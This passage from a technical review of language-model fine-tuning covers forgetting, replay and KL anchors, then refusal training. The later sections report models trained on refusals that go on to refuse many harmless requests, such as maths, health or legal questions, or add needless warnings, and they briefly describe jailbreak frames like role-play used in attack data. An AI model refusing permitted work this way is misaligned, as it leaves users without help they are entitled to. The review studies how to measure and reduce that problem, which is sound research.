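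In a wider comparison, every model reached a target loss on Spanish when the penalty was weak, but forgot severely. Strong penalties prevented the forgetting, but they also kept the smallest or most heavily trained models from reaching the target. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, but replay made a much bigger difference than size.

Developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so the limit could matter in practice. Marek and colleagues infer capacity from model size and pretraining loss, and they used small models in every experiment except the Verilog one. Teaching a model to refuse probably requires much less new information than teaching it Spanish, so safety training may reach this limit less often.

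Larger models forgot more in Riemer and colleagues' fine-tuning runs without replay or KL, with forgetting rising from 9.3 points in the smallest model to 20.9 in the largest. They had chosen the learning rate in trials with the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for all four models, so it may have been too high for the larger ones. Marek and colleagues found that lower learning rates reduce forgetting but need more steps to learn the same amount, and that replay allows fast training at a high rate.

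### Why knowledge tests made unprompted samples look sufficient

The Verilog experiment used only multiple-choice tests. Such tests can miss most of the damage from fine-tuning, as Shi and colleagues found when they taught models new facts. Their models' MMLU scores barely fell, but their written answers became much worse. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of replies from which a program could extract no answer rose from 6% to 45%. The models may have retained much of the knowledge they needed, but they often failed to write answers in the required form.

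With replay on unprompted samples, the model lost only 0.8 points on MMLU, but 14.2 on IFEval and 15.9 on HumanEval+. The samples resemble articles, stories and code files. They draw on much of what a model learned in pretraining but rarely on how it responds to a user, so a penalty on them protects chat behaviour only through shared parameters. Replay on answers to general instructions protected chat behaviour much better.

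Both findings can be right. Ordinary fine-tuning on Verilog reduced Llama's scores on the knowledge tests, and unprompted replay prevented nearly all of that loss. Marek and colleagues didn't test whether Llama also kept its ability to follow instructions. Shi and colleagues copied only the sampling method and used their own training settings, so their results don't measure how well the complete method performs.

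Drayson's trials with a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model suggest the same dependence on context. The replay data was the model's own answers to chat and instruction-following prompts.

| Training | IFEval | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 88.7 | 85.8 |
| New data without replay | 86.1 | 81.7 |
| New data with replay | 88.2 | 81.1 |

Replay restored most of the lost instruction following but none of the lost mathematics performance. Drayson changed other training settings between trials, so this result is only suggestive. For the 120-billion-parameter model, the replay data also included samples of the model's reasoning and some of its original instruction data. That model kept its mathematics score, which was 93.6% before training and 94.0% after.

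### Protection beyond the replayed tasks

Replay can protect tasks that it doesn't contain, and more varied replay seems to protect more of them. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to recognise the stance of Chinese texts, with replay from either one earlier task or four (academic knowledge, grade-school mathematics, common sense and reading comprehension). They then tested the model on four other tasks that were not in the replay data.

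| Replay | Change on tasks outside the replay | Gain on new task |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.34 | about 28 |
| One task | −3.99 | about 28 |
| Four tasks, stored examples | +0.86 | about 28 |
| Four tasks, self-generated | +1.07 | about 28 |

Self-generated questions and answers again did as well as stored ones. However, the excluded tasks, which included another set of arithmetic word problems and another of science questions, were fairly close to the replayed ones. The result therefore doesn't show that replay protects very different behaviour, such as refusing or writing long answers.

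Cho and colleagues also gave the model information about the new task, medical questions, and asked it to choose two of the four tasks for replay. With the 4-billion-parameter model, 95.7% of previously correct answers on the excluded tasks stayed correct, compared with 92.9% when the two tasks were chosen at random. Letting the model choose did not help with smaller models.

Overall accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Averaged over two runs without replay, accuracy on the excluded tasks rose by only 0.05 points, but 3.56% of answers changed from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right.

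### Replay that changes behaviour and format

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that general data is not always a good anchor. It combines 28 benchmarks to measure what a model can do, how it behaves by default (including the length and layout of its answers and its willingness to answer), and how reliably it follows instructions and keeps to required formats.

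Thede and colleagues adapted chat models to legal work using about 30,000 legal examples and 30,000 general ones from public instruction datasets. They used the general examples as replay, with ordinary next-token loss. For comparison, they trained three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on legal data alone, with the same training budget. They made the same comparison for DPO, using general preference data as replay.

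Replay reduced forgetting for some abilities and models but increased it for others, mainly in default behaviour and in following instructions and formats. Even with replay in the mixture, supervised fine-tuning reduced the measure of answer length and detail by 36% in Llama models and 39% in Gemma models. Such changes are not always a loss, because some users may prefer shorter answers.

A likely reason is that other people or models wrote the general examples, and next-token loss trains a model towards their length and layout. Shi and colleagues saw a similar problem when they replayed answers from a collection instead of the model's own. Thede and colleagues did not try self-generated answers or a KL penalty on the replay data, so their result is evidence only against replaying borrowed instruction data with next-token loss.

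They also tested whether models refused unsafe requests. Models trained entirely on Tulu 3, a large public collection of general instructions and preferences, lost more of their tendency to refuse than models trained on the legal mixture. General data can therefore weaken safety even when it contains nothing intended to do so.

Drayson's large model, by contrast, improved on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks with tools. Its harm score fell from 78.6% to 73.4% without reasoning and from 55.4% to 53.8% with it. Drayson did not train a version of this model without replay, so the improvement may have come from the new data.

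## Training on the model's own outputs as an unstated anchor

Self-generated replay uses the initial model's outputs to preserve old behaviour. Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own outputs, but as training data for the new task, and this can limit drift even without replay or a KL penalty. This training is on-policy, meaning that each update uses responses sampled from the current model. Supervised fine-tuning is usually off-policy, because people or other models wrote the responses. The experiments below involve ordinary fine-tuning on tasks such as mathematics, so they apply to safety training only by analogy.

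### The nearest acceptable model

Suppose that S is the set of acceptable answers to a prompt, and that the initial model p gives one of them with probability p(S). Let q be any distribution that contains only acceptable answers. For every answer in S, p(y) = p(S) × p(y|S), so the reverse KL of q from the initial model is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln [q(y)/p(y)] = KL(q‖p(·|S)) − ln p(S)

The last term is the same for every q, and the divergence before it is zero only when q equals p(·|S). The nearest acceptable distribution is therefore the initial model with its unacceptable answers removed and the rest scaled up in proportion. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives this proof. If the initial model gives an acceptable answer 20% of the time, the reverse KL is −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), and it rises to 4.61 nats if the model does so 1% of the time.

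If acceptable answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, then as β approaches zero, exponentially tilting the initial model leads to the same distribution.

Forward KL averages over the initial model's answers, so it is infinite for a model that never gives an answer the initial model sometimes gave. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing models with the same success rate, below 100%. If training raises the success rate from z to α, the lowest possible forward KL is

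KL(p‖q) = z ln (z/α) + (1 − z) ln [(1 − z)/(1 − α)]

A model reaches this minimum by keeping the initial proportions among acceptable answers and among unacceptable ones. The same model also has the lowest reverse KL for that success rate, though the forward and reverse KL values differ.

In the following invented example, the initial model gives one acceptable answer 16% of the time and another 4% of the time.

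| Model | Common answer | Rare answer | Unacceptable | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 16% | 4% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Initial proportions kept | 72% | 18% | 10% | 1.15 | 1.36 |
| Exact policy gradient | 85% | 5% | 10% | 1.23 | 1.39 |
| Mostly the rare answer | 1% | 89% | 10% | 2.53 | 1.98 |
| Initial proportions, no failures | 80% | 20% | 0% | 1.61 | Infinite |
| Only the rare answer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.22 | Infinite |

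When a model gives one correct answer often and another rarely, supervised fine-tuning on solutions that all use the rare answer would move the model far from its original distribution without improving accuracy. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers the model samples, and the model samples the common one more often. For safety training, the same reasoning favours training on safe answers that the model would write itself.

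Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy gradient training converges to the nearest acceptable model. Their proof assumes that each round fits the accepted samples almost perfectly, whereas ordinary training takes small steps. It also assumes that the possible models form a family with a special geometry, which neural networks generally lack. In the example, following the exact gradient on the three logits makes the common answer more dominant than the projection would, but the reverse KL is only slightly above the minimum.

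If equally acceptable answers start out equally likely, exact policy gradients keep them equally likely. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) uses this symmetry to explain forgetting in a simple classifier. Supervised training on correct answers also fits the arbitrary style of the demonstrations, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Reinforcement learning avoids this source of interference.

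The projection result covers only the training prompts. Whether staying close on those prompts protects other abilities is a question for experiments.

### Forgetting and KL in *RL's Razor*

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained OpenVLA-7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in a simulation. They trained the language models with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a simple reward for success and no KL penalty. Two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, wrote the mathematics and chemistry solutions used for supervised fine-tuning.

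To avoid depending on one choice of settings, the study trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. It measured forgetting in the language models on six benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval, and in the robot on opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with little forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with a loss of old abilities, which was most severe when the new task was mathematics.

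They looked for the cause in a small network that could train to convergence. The new task was to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct labels for an image of a 4. The network had previously learned both this task and how to recognize clothing, and they measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

Forward KL from the initial network, measured on the digit task, explained 96% of the variance in forgetting across both training methods. Reverse KL explained 93%, so the direction of the KL mattered little here. Measures of change in weights or activations explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, forward KL explained 71%.

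Shenfeld and colleagues then ran supervised training with "oracle" labels, drawn from the correct distribution closest to the initial network. This run forgot less than reinforcement learning. The network had originally learned to choose at random among digits of the right parity, so the oracle labels required little change. A network that already did this perfectly would have needed no change, while learning to label every even digit "0" would have required a reverse KL of ln 5, again 1.61 nats. They define the oracle using forward KL, which is infinite if the initial network ever errs and the oracle never does, but keeping the initial proportions among correct labels is the natural solution under either forward or reverse KL.

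A second network, trained by supervised learning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning, showed the same trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. The distribution that training produced therefore mattered more than the algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain the mechanism by which a larger shift on the new task disrupts old abilities.

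### Saved answers and fresh answers

*Retaining by Doing*, presented at ICML in 2026, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model trained on instruction following, MMLU questions or Countdown, a puzzle that combines given numbers to reach a target. The study then tested each model for forgetting on the other two tasks, plus a mathematics benchmark and two sets of safety prompts.

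The study compared GRPO with two kinds of supervised training. One used correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The other, Self-SFT, used correct answers that the initial model had written before training. The table shows the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points, and the forward KL from the initial model on the new task.

| Model | Training | Drop after MMLU | KL on MMLU | Drop after Countdown | KL on Countdown |
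|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Larger model's answers | 28.9 | 48.4 | 24.2 | 1,254.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Self-SFT | 34.6 | 39.3 | 25.3 | 796.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 0.3 | 4.1 | −0.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Larger model's answers | 11.9 | 9.2 | 29.5 | 846.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Self-SFT | 14.0 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 896.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 34.9 |

GRPO had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every comparison, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But KL and forgetting were less closely related than in their experiments, with a correlation of 0.52 across all models, methods and tasks. Llama showed no forgetting after training on Countdown, with a KL of 70.6, while Qwen dropped 14 points after training on MMLU, with a KL of 3.0. KL values may not be comparable between tasks, because longer responses can accumulate more KL.

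Self-SFT's failure is surprising because it trained on the initial model's own correct answers, which form the nearest acceptable distribution. Llama's high KL shows that it did not stay near that distribution. Self-SFT drew only five answers per prompt, and a model that trains repeatedly on a few saved answers can learn their exact wording. Saved answers keep changing the model even after it has learned the task, whereas training on fresh samples of its own answers gives an average gradient of zero if all of them are acceptable.

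Regularly replacing the saved answers prevented most of the forgetting. When the Qwen models generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised training matched the accuracy reached with the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Training on answers saved throughout a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting in Self-SFT, but accuracy on the new task stayed lower, even after ten passes.

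### Distributions with one peak or several

In *Retaining by Doing*, the relevant KL is between the policy and a target distribution, not between the policy and the initial model. Supervised training minimises forward KL, which is mass-covering, while reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL, which is mode-seeking. Mode-seeking might let a policy abandon old behaviour, so readers might expect reinforcement learning to forget more.

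The study tested this intuition with distributions on a line, where one peak represented old knowledge and another the new task. A policy with only one peak had to move or stretch to reach the new task. By the time it covered 90% of the new peak, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL, which matches the intuition.

When the policy already had two peaks, the result reversed. Forward KL drew probability away from the old peak and reduced the overlap by 0.12, while reverse KL moved the other peak to the new task and left the old one largely intact. A language model can produce many kinds of answer, so the study treats two peaks as the more realistic case. But reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was further away.

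Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove a version of this result. Suppose that the old and new peaks do not overlap and that the policy gives the old one a weight of w. Supervised training on new data alone then has a forward KL of

−ln (1 − w) + the divergence within the new peak

When w is 0.75, the first term is 1.39 nats, and it falls to zero only when the old peak disappears. Reverse KL preserves the old peak, but its target in this proof explicitly includes old behaviour, while the supervised data do not. If a share of old data is mixed into the supervised training, the old peak keeps that share of the probability. Much of the difference therefore comes from including old behaviour in the target, as an anchor does.

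This account also does not include prompts, so it describes competition between possible answers to the same question better than it describes a model losing the ability to follow instructions after training on arithmetic.

### On-policy data or negative examples

Besides using a different source of data, reinforcement learning differs from supervised training in that it can lower the probability of wrong answers and weights updates by how each answer compares with other sampled answers to the same question. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, attribute reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting to this weighting. GRPO makes no update when every sampled answer to a question earns the same reward, so it doesn't train the model on questions it always gets right or always gets wrong, while supervised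 training pushes the model towards the given answer on both.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes both text and images, was trained on seven visual tasks in turn. Final accuracy averaged 10.4 points below each task's best level with supervised training and 2.3 points below with GRPO. But GRPO used a learning rate one-tenth as high, which could explain part of the gap.

Removing the KL penalty lowered average accuracy on the seven tasks only from 60.0% to 59.5%, but training became unstable and needed restarts. The penalty also seems to have helped the model avoid describing objects that are not in an image. On POPE, which tests for this error, the score with reasoning fell from 88.5% to 74.2% without the penalty.

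Shenfeld and colleagues interpret Lai and colleagues as crediting negative examples with reducing forgetting, and tested that idea on the chemistry task. REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method, was used to train only on correct answers sampled from the model, and it caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, an off-policy method that compares correct answers with wrong ones from another model, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

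*Retaining by Doing* also found little forgetting with REINFORCE. Training Llama-3.1-8B on Countdown with REINFORCE raised its scores on other tasks by 0.8 points, whereas supervised training lowered them by 36.4. However, REINFORCE improved the Countdown score by only 7.5 points, compared with 25.5 for supervised training and 60.4 for GRPO, so the model may have forgotten less because it learned less. The matched comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues is stronger evidence that a model can avoid forgetting without negative examples.

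This does not fully refute Lai and colleagues, because their explanation overlaps with the on-policy explanation. If a model always answers a question correctly, REINFORCE's average update is zero, and GRPO also removes the noise around that average. Skipping questions the model always fails cannot be enough to prevent forgetting, since Self-SFT skips them too and still causes forgetting.

A controlled distillation experiment suggests that sampling responses from the model being trained may not be what limits side effects. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained small Llama and Qwen students to match a larger teacher's next-token probabilities. They varied which model wrote the responses, the direction of the KL divergence between student and teacher, and the learning rate. In Llama, the average score on seven other benchmarks changed by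 at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 0.00001, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at 0.00005. Which model wrote the responses made little difference.

In this setting, sampling from the student determines only the contexts, and the teacher always provides the target. In reinforcement learning, sampling also determines the target, which is a reweighted version of the model's own behaviour. Piskorz and colleagues therefore show that on-policy contexts alone do not prevent forgetting, which fits the finding that the final distribution matters more than the algorithm. Learning rate alone is unlikely to explain the results in *RL's Razor*, because Shenfeld and colleagues tried overlapping ranges of learning rates for both methods and compared the best trade-offs.

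### A predictor that works poorly as a penalty

In experiments by Shi and colleagues, a forward-KL penalty on the new factual answers prevented far less forgetting than the same penalty on general instructions. This result is in tension with the idea that forgetting depends on forward KL on the new task, because penalizing that KL should then prevent forgetting.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, also found such a KL penalty unreliable. They trained chat models on invented news stories and on biomedical documents. With the news stories, ordinary fine-tuning reduced Qwen2.5-3B's mathematics score from 37.2% to 23.9%, while adding the penalty kept it at 36.2%. In the 7B model, the score fell from 49.9% to 24.5% without the penalty and to 27.6% with it.

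They also tested KL on the training documents as a predictor. Across training methods, it correlated positively with forgetting for the news stories, with coefficients from 0.22 to 0.54, but three of the four correlations for the biomedical documents were negative. Each correlation rests on only six results, so these are weak evidence against the relationship, but they give a reason to doubt that it always holds.

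A measure that predicts damage well can still fail as a penalty when the same updates cause both. In the earlier two-parameter example, let ability A stand for the new task's contexts and ability B for an old skill. Without an anchor, training moves both parameters equally, so drift in A predicts drift in B perfectly. An anchor on A reduces drift in A but not in B, so the old skill is damaged as much as it would be without the anchor.

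The oracle labels in *RL's Razor* were also an intervention, and they worked. They changed the training target instead of adding a penalty. The labels were already close to the network's own behaviour, so fitting them required less change to its parameters. Shi and colleagues kept the short factual answers as the training target and added a penalty that opposed their effect in some contexts. Training on a nearby target can therefore prevent damage that remains when a penalty is added to training on a distant one.

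The two experiments also computed KL on different responses. Forward KL over whole responses averages over the responses the initial model would have written to the new questions. Shi and colleagues computed their penalty on the new answers, which were much shorter than the model's usual replies. A model that learns new facts also can't stay as close to the initial model. If the initial model gives a correct fact 0.1% of the time, teaching the model always to give it requires a reverse KL of at least 6.9 nats on that question, whatever the training method.

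*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the loss on an old task, but the bound depends on KL divergence measured on the old task's prompts, not the new task's. KL on the new task is therefore best treated as an indicator of how far training has moved the model, at least until an experiment shows that it causes forgetting.

Such an experiment would train one model to the same accuracy on a new task in four ways, varying KL on the new task and on old tasks separately. The first run would use reinforcement learning, and the second would use supervised solutions far from the model's own. The third would train on the same solutions as the second but add a forward-KL penalty on the initial model's answers to the new prompts, strong enough to match the new-task KL of the reinforcement learning run. The fourth would apply the penalty to general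 instructions instead and leave new-task KL high. All four would need the same search over learning rates.

If new-task KL causes forgetting, the third run should forget as little as reinforcement learning does, and the fourth should still forget. If it is only an indicator, the fourth should forget little despite its high new-task KL. The success of general instructions in Shi and colleagues' experiments favours the second outcome, and measuring new-task KL in those trained models would be an easy first test.

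## Benign prompts in refusal training and the spread of over-refusal

In refusal training, the target reply to nearly every harmful request is a refusal. A model can fit this data by refusing everything, because the data includes no requests that it should answer. The benign prompts in the anchor supply those requests, and the choice of prompts affects which requests the model refuses after training.

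### Training on refusals alone

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) trained models without any benign prompts as a baseline for a more selective method. They used six instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The requests fell into five categories: crime, hate, sexual content, health advice and legal opinions. In each run, they trained one model on about 700 prompts from one category, paired with stock refusals, then tested it on 500 new prompts from that category and 500 harmless ones.

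Across the 30 runs, the refusal rate for targeted prompts rose to between 93% and 100%. The refusal rate for harmless prompts rose from at most 1.4% before training to between 18.6% and 99.2% after. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B refused at least 92% of harmless prompts regardless of which category they were trained on. The table gives percentages for Gemma-3-4B, which refused 0.4% of harmless prompts before training.

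| Training category | Targeted prompts refused before | Targeted prompts refused after | Harmless prompts refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 64.6 | 99.6 | 18.6 |
| Crime | 34.8 | 99.8 | 57.0 |
| Sexual content | 8.0 | 99.6 | 68.6 |
| Health advice | 4.6 | 99.4 | 83.4 |
| Legal opinions | 1.0 | 99.2 | 90.8 |

The less the model had refused a category before training, the further refusal spread, perhaps because the model had to change more to learn those refusals. Another possible explanation is that health and legal questions, which sound like ordinary requests for advice, have more in common with the harmless prompts.

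How much refusal spreads to harmless prompts also depends on how far the weights are moved toward refusal. In another baseline, Kasliwal and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma to refuse the targeted prompts and another to comply with them, then added a multiple of the difference in weights to the initial model. Neither copy was trained on benign prompts. For health advice, a multiple of 1 gave 47.2% refusal of targeted prompts and 4.2% of harmless ones. A multiple of 1.5 gave 89.0% and 40.2%, and a multiple of 2 gave 99.0% and 89.2%. Most of the over-refusal therefore came with the last 10 points of targeted refusal. The refusal-only runs each used a single setting, so a shorter run might have caused less over-refusal.

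### Why refusal spreads

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* explains the spread with the Jacobian J, which links changes in the parameters to changes in the logits. One training step on prompt x makes its reply more likely after another prompt x′, to a degree that grows with the size of

K(x′, x) = J(x′) J(x)ᵀ

The paper applies this to the first token of the reply, which largely determines whether the model refuses. It found that K was large between harmful prompts and harmless prompts with alarming wording, and that it changed little during training. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore raised refusal of both. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on 1,000 refusals and 20,000 Alpaca examples, the probability of refusal temporarily rose to about 10% even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

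An invented example shows how different anchors could limit the spread. Suppose a model's refusal logit is the sum of a general weight that applies to every prompt, a wording weight for alarming language, and an intent weight for harmful aims. Before training, the logit is −3 for every prompt, which means 5% refusal. Training has to raise it to 3, or 95% refusal, for harmful prompts, so the three weights must rise by 6 in total. For the table, suppose also that the anchor keeps the refusal rate on its own prompts unchanged, and that training otherwise changes the weights as little as possible.

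| Anchor prompts | Rise in general, wording and intent weights | Harmful prompts refused | Alarming but harmless prompts refused | Ordinary prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2, 2 | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| Ordinary | 0, 3, 3 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Alarming but harmless | 0, 0, 6 | 95% | 5% | 5% |

Including ordinary prompts in refusal training keeps the model from refusing prompts in general, but it can still learn to refuse based on wording. Training on harmless prompts that sound alarming makes it rely on intent instead, and in this example also prevents it from refusing ordinary prompts.

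### Benign prompts made from the harmful ones

Xue and colleagues derive such an anchor from the harmful training data. They use the term "refusal trigger" for the wording that remains in a harmful request after the words that show harmful intent are removed. To extract it, they ask GPT-4o to list the harmless events in the request and rewrite the request with as few changes as possible. A request for steps to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents becomes a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve them legally. If GPT-4o declines to answer the rewritten request, they repeat the extraction with a different random seed.

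These rewritten requests do provoke refusals. An "uncensored" Llama 3 model, which others had altered so that it rarely refused, initially refused 3.6% of them. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When training also included benign examples, weighted four times as heavily as refusals in the loss, it still refused 71.4%. With looser rewordings that dropped some of the events and objects, this rate fell to 45.4%. In a similar experiment with Llama 2, ordinary prompts that the model refused were also closer to the triggers in its activations than those it answered.

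Xue and colleagues then compared 248 trigger-matched prompts with about 22,000 Alpaca examples as the benign half of training. They used three training methods: supervised fine-tuning, a variant of it that puts a short agreeable opening before each refusal, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The table's first four result columns give the percentage of harmless prompts the model refused, and the last two give the percentage of harmful prompts it did not refuse. Koala contains general requests, GSM8K contains school mathematics, and JailbreakBench has matching harmless and harmful sets.

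| Model and training | Koala | GSM8K | OR-Bench-Hard | JailbreakBench, harmless | JailbreakBench, harmful | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before | 5.0 | 0 | 16.8 | 10 | 80 | 85.7 |
| Supervised, Alpaca | 57.2 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 96 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Supervised, matched | 21.1 | 1.0 | 59.2 | 56 | 3 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, Alpaca | 6.7 | 0 | 98.5 | 67 | 0 | 8.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, matched | 4.4 | 0 | 57.1 | 18 | 5 | 25.3 |
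| Qwen 2.5, before | 3.3 | 0 | 10.4 | 6 | 78 | 90.7 |
| Supervised, Alpaca | 43.3 | 30.4 | 99.6 | 90 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Supervised, matched | 15.0 | 0 | 51.6 | 75 | 1 | 4.9 |
| Llama 2, before | 7.8 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 56 | 36 | 47.6 |
| Agreeable opening, Alpaca | 33.3 | 51.2 | 99.9 | 92 | 0 | 18.2 |
| Agreeable opening, matched | 12.2 | 1.0 | 55.3 | 39 | 5 | 25.1 |

The matched prompts led to less over-refusal than Alpaca in every comparison where the Alpaca run had any. Xue and colleagues write that refusal fell below its initial level, but in most cases it stayed well above that level. On OR-Bench-Hard, for example, all the trained models still refused more than half of the harmless prompts.

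With Alpaca as the source of benign training prompts, the supervised Llama 3 model refused 100% of harmful and 96% of harmless JailbreakBench prompts. Using the matched prompts instead widened the gap between these refusal rates from 4 to 41 percentage points, and from 33 to 77 points in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with Alpaca barely changed results on Koala and GSM8K, and the extra refusals were mostly of prompts that look dangerous. This resembles the hypothetical case in which the anchor consists of ordinary prompts.

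After supervised training with Alpaca, the model refused 96% of school mathematics problems, a surprisingly high rate after training on 22,000 proper answers. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Llama-3-8B trained on a similar mixture with 20,000 Alpaca examples and answered between 59% and 94% of prompts on five over-refusal tests. The Alpaca examples may have had little influence in the runs by Xue and colleagues, which would exaggerate the benefit of matching.

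Another of their experiments is better controlled because it compares the matched prompts with looser versions of the same prompts. Refusal on Koala rose from 21.1% with the originals to 54.6% when the looser versions could omit one entity, event or action, and to 60.3% when they could omit any number. Closeness to the harmful prompts therefore affected refusal even when the dataset stayed the same.

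### Benign prompts framed like attacks

A request can also look dangerous because of the frame around it, such as a role-play or a hypothetical story. Attackers use these frames to get harmful answers, so safety training often includes them. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, took 5,000 harmful prompts of this kind from the WildJailbreak collection and sampled 64 responses to each from the model they wanted to train. They kept the prompts that produced harmful responses sometimes but not always, and used one of the model's safe responses to each as the training target.

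They trained on either the hardest half of these prompts or a random half. In the mixed runs, they alternated the same attacks with harmless prompts in similar frames, each paired with a response in which the model had not refused. A control run trained only on plain harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and of harmless prompts the models refused, with Llama-3-8B before the slash and Llama-3.2-3B after it.

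| Training data | Successful attacks | Harmless, attack-like prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 / 20.1 | 22.4 / 14.3 | 4.5 / 5.1 |
| Plain harmless prompts | 12.8 / 11.8 | 32.4 / 17.6 | 4.7 / 4.1 |
| Hardest attacks | 2.1 / 1.1 | 83.8 / 90.0 | 32.0 / 55.1 |
| Hardest attacks, mixed | 5.1 / 3.4 | 49.0 / 66.2 | 14.3 / 19.0 |
| Random attacks | 3.1 / 0.9 | 78.6 / 91.4 | 35.7 / 43.5 |
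| Random attacks, mixed | 7.9 / 6.8 | 30.0 / 52.4 | 16.7 / 13.7 |

Training on attacks alone caused severe over-refusal, even though the model had written all the target responses itself. *Retaining by Doing* also found that saved samples of a model's own answers did not prevent forgetting. Mixing in benign prompts removed much of the over-refusal, but in every mixed run the model still refused harmless prompts that resembled attacks more often than it had before training.

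Choosing the hardest attacks lowered attack success in the mixed runs, but it raised refusal of attack-like harmless prompts by 14 to 19 points on this test. Which selection is better depends on how a developer weighs successful attacks against needless refusals. Gupta and colleagues did not mix the attacks with plain harmless prompts, so the experiment shows that benign prompts help, but not how much of the benefit comes from their attack-like framing.

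### Answers that separate safe and unsafe readings

Many alarming prompts are ambiguous, and the answers in the training data can address this directly. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides about 15,000 training examples for this purpose. One language model writes prompts that look harmful but are not, using people, objects and ideas extracted from toxic prompts. A second model judges whether each prompt is really unsafe, and the first uses this feedback to improve its prompts. The dataset keeps a prompt only if at least one of several test models refuses it and a further check finds it harmless. The answers distinguish safe from unsafe interpretations, give detailed help with the safe ones, and explain the risks of the others.

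Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on 12,000 general examples and 1,300 from FalseReject (about 90:10), and compared them with models trained on the general examples alone. The general examples came from Tulu 3 for ordinary models and from OpenThoughts, a collection of worked reasoning, for reasoning models. The ordinary models already refused nearly all harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage of acceptable responses for two of the five models they trained.

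| Model and data | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | FalseReject test (harmless) | SORRY-Bench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Tulu 3 | 44.6 | 57.4 | 94.7 |
| With FalseReject | 64.7 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, OpenThoughts | 98.3 | 97.3 | 32.9 |
| With FalseReject | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Tulu 3 | 53.3 | 65.5 | 91.8 |
| With FalseReject | 77.5 | 99.2 | 94.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, OpenThoughts | 97.8 | 96.7 | 44.4 |
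| With FalseReject | 99.9 | 100.0 | 96.7 |

The near-perfect scores on the FalseReject test come partly from training on prompts made by the same process as the test prompts. OR-Bench-Hard is a better measure of transfer, and the ordinary models improved on it by 20 to 24 points. Their MMLU and GSM8K scores stayed about the same or rose slightly.

In the reasoning models, training on examples built around harmless prompts made responses to harmful ones much safer. The answers in those examples probably taught the models to look for an unsafe interpretation and withhold help with it. But the scoring accepts a response that helps only with the safe part of a request, whether the prompt is harmful or harmless. A model that responded this way to every prompt could score close to 100% on all three tests without learning which prompts were harmful. The results therefore show that the models stopped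 refusing outright, but they may still answer plain questions with unnecessary warnings about risks.

### KL or next-token loss on benign answers

*Beyond Safe Answers* trains reasoning models to prefer the safer of several sampled responses. It anchors them with a forward-KL penalty towards the initial model, computed on the answers in 915 benign examples. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered 95.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Safety training reduced this to 37.2% without the penalty and 74.4% with it. The anchor therefore prevented nearly two-thirds of the loss, and it also protected general reasoning.

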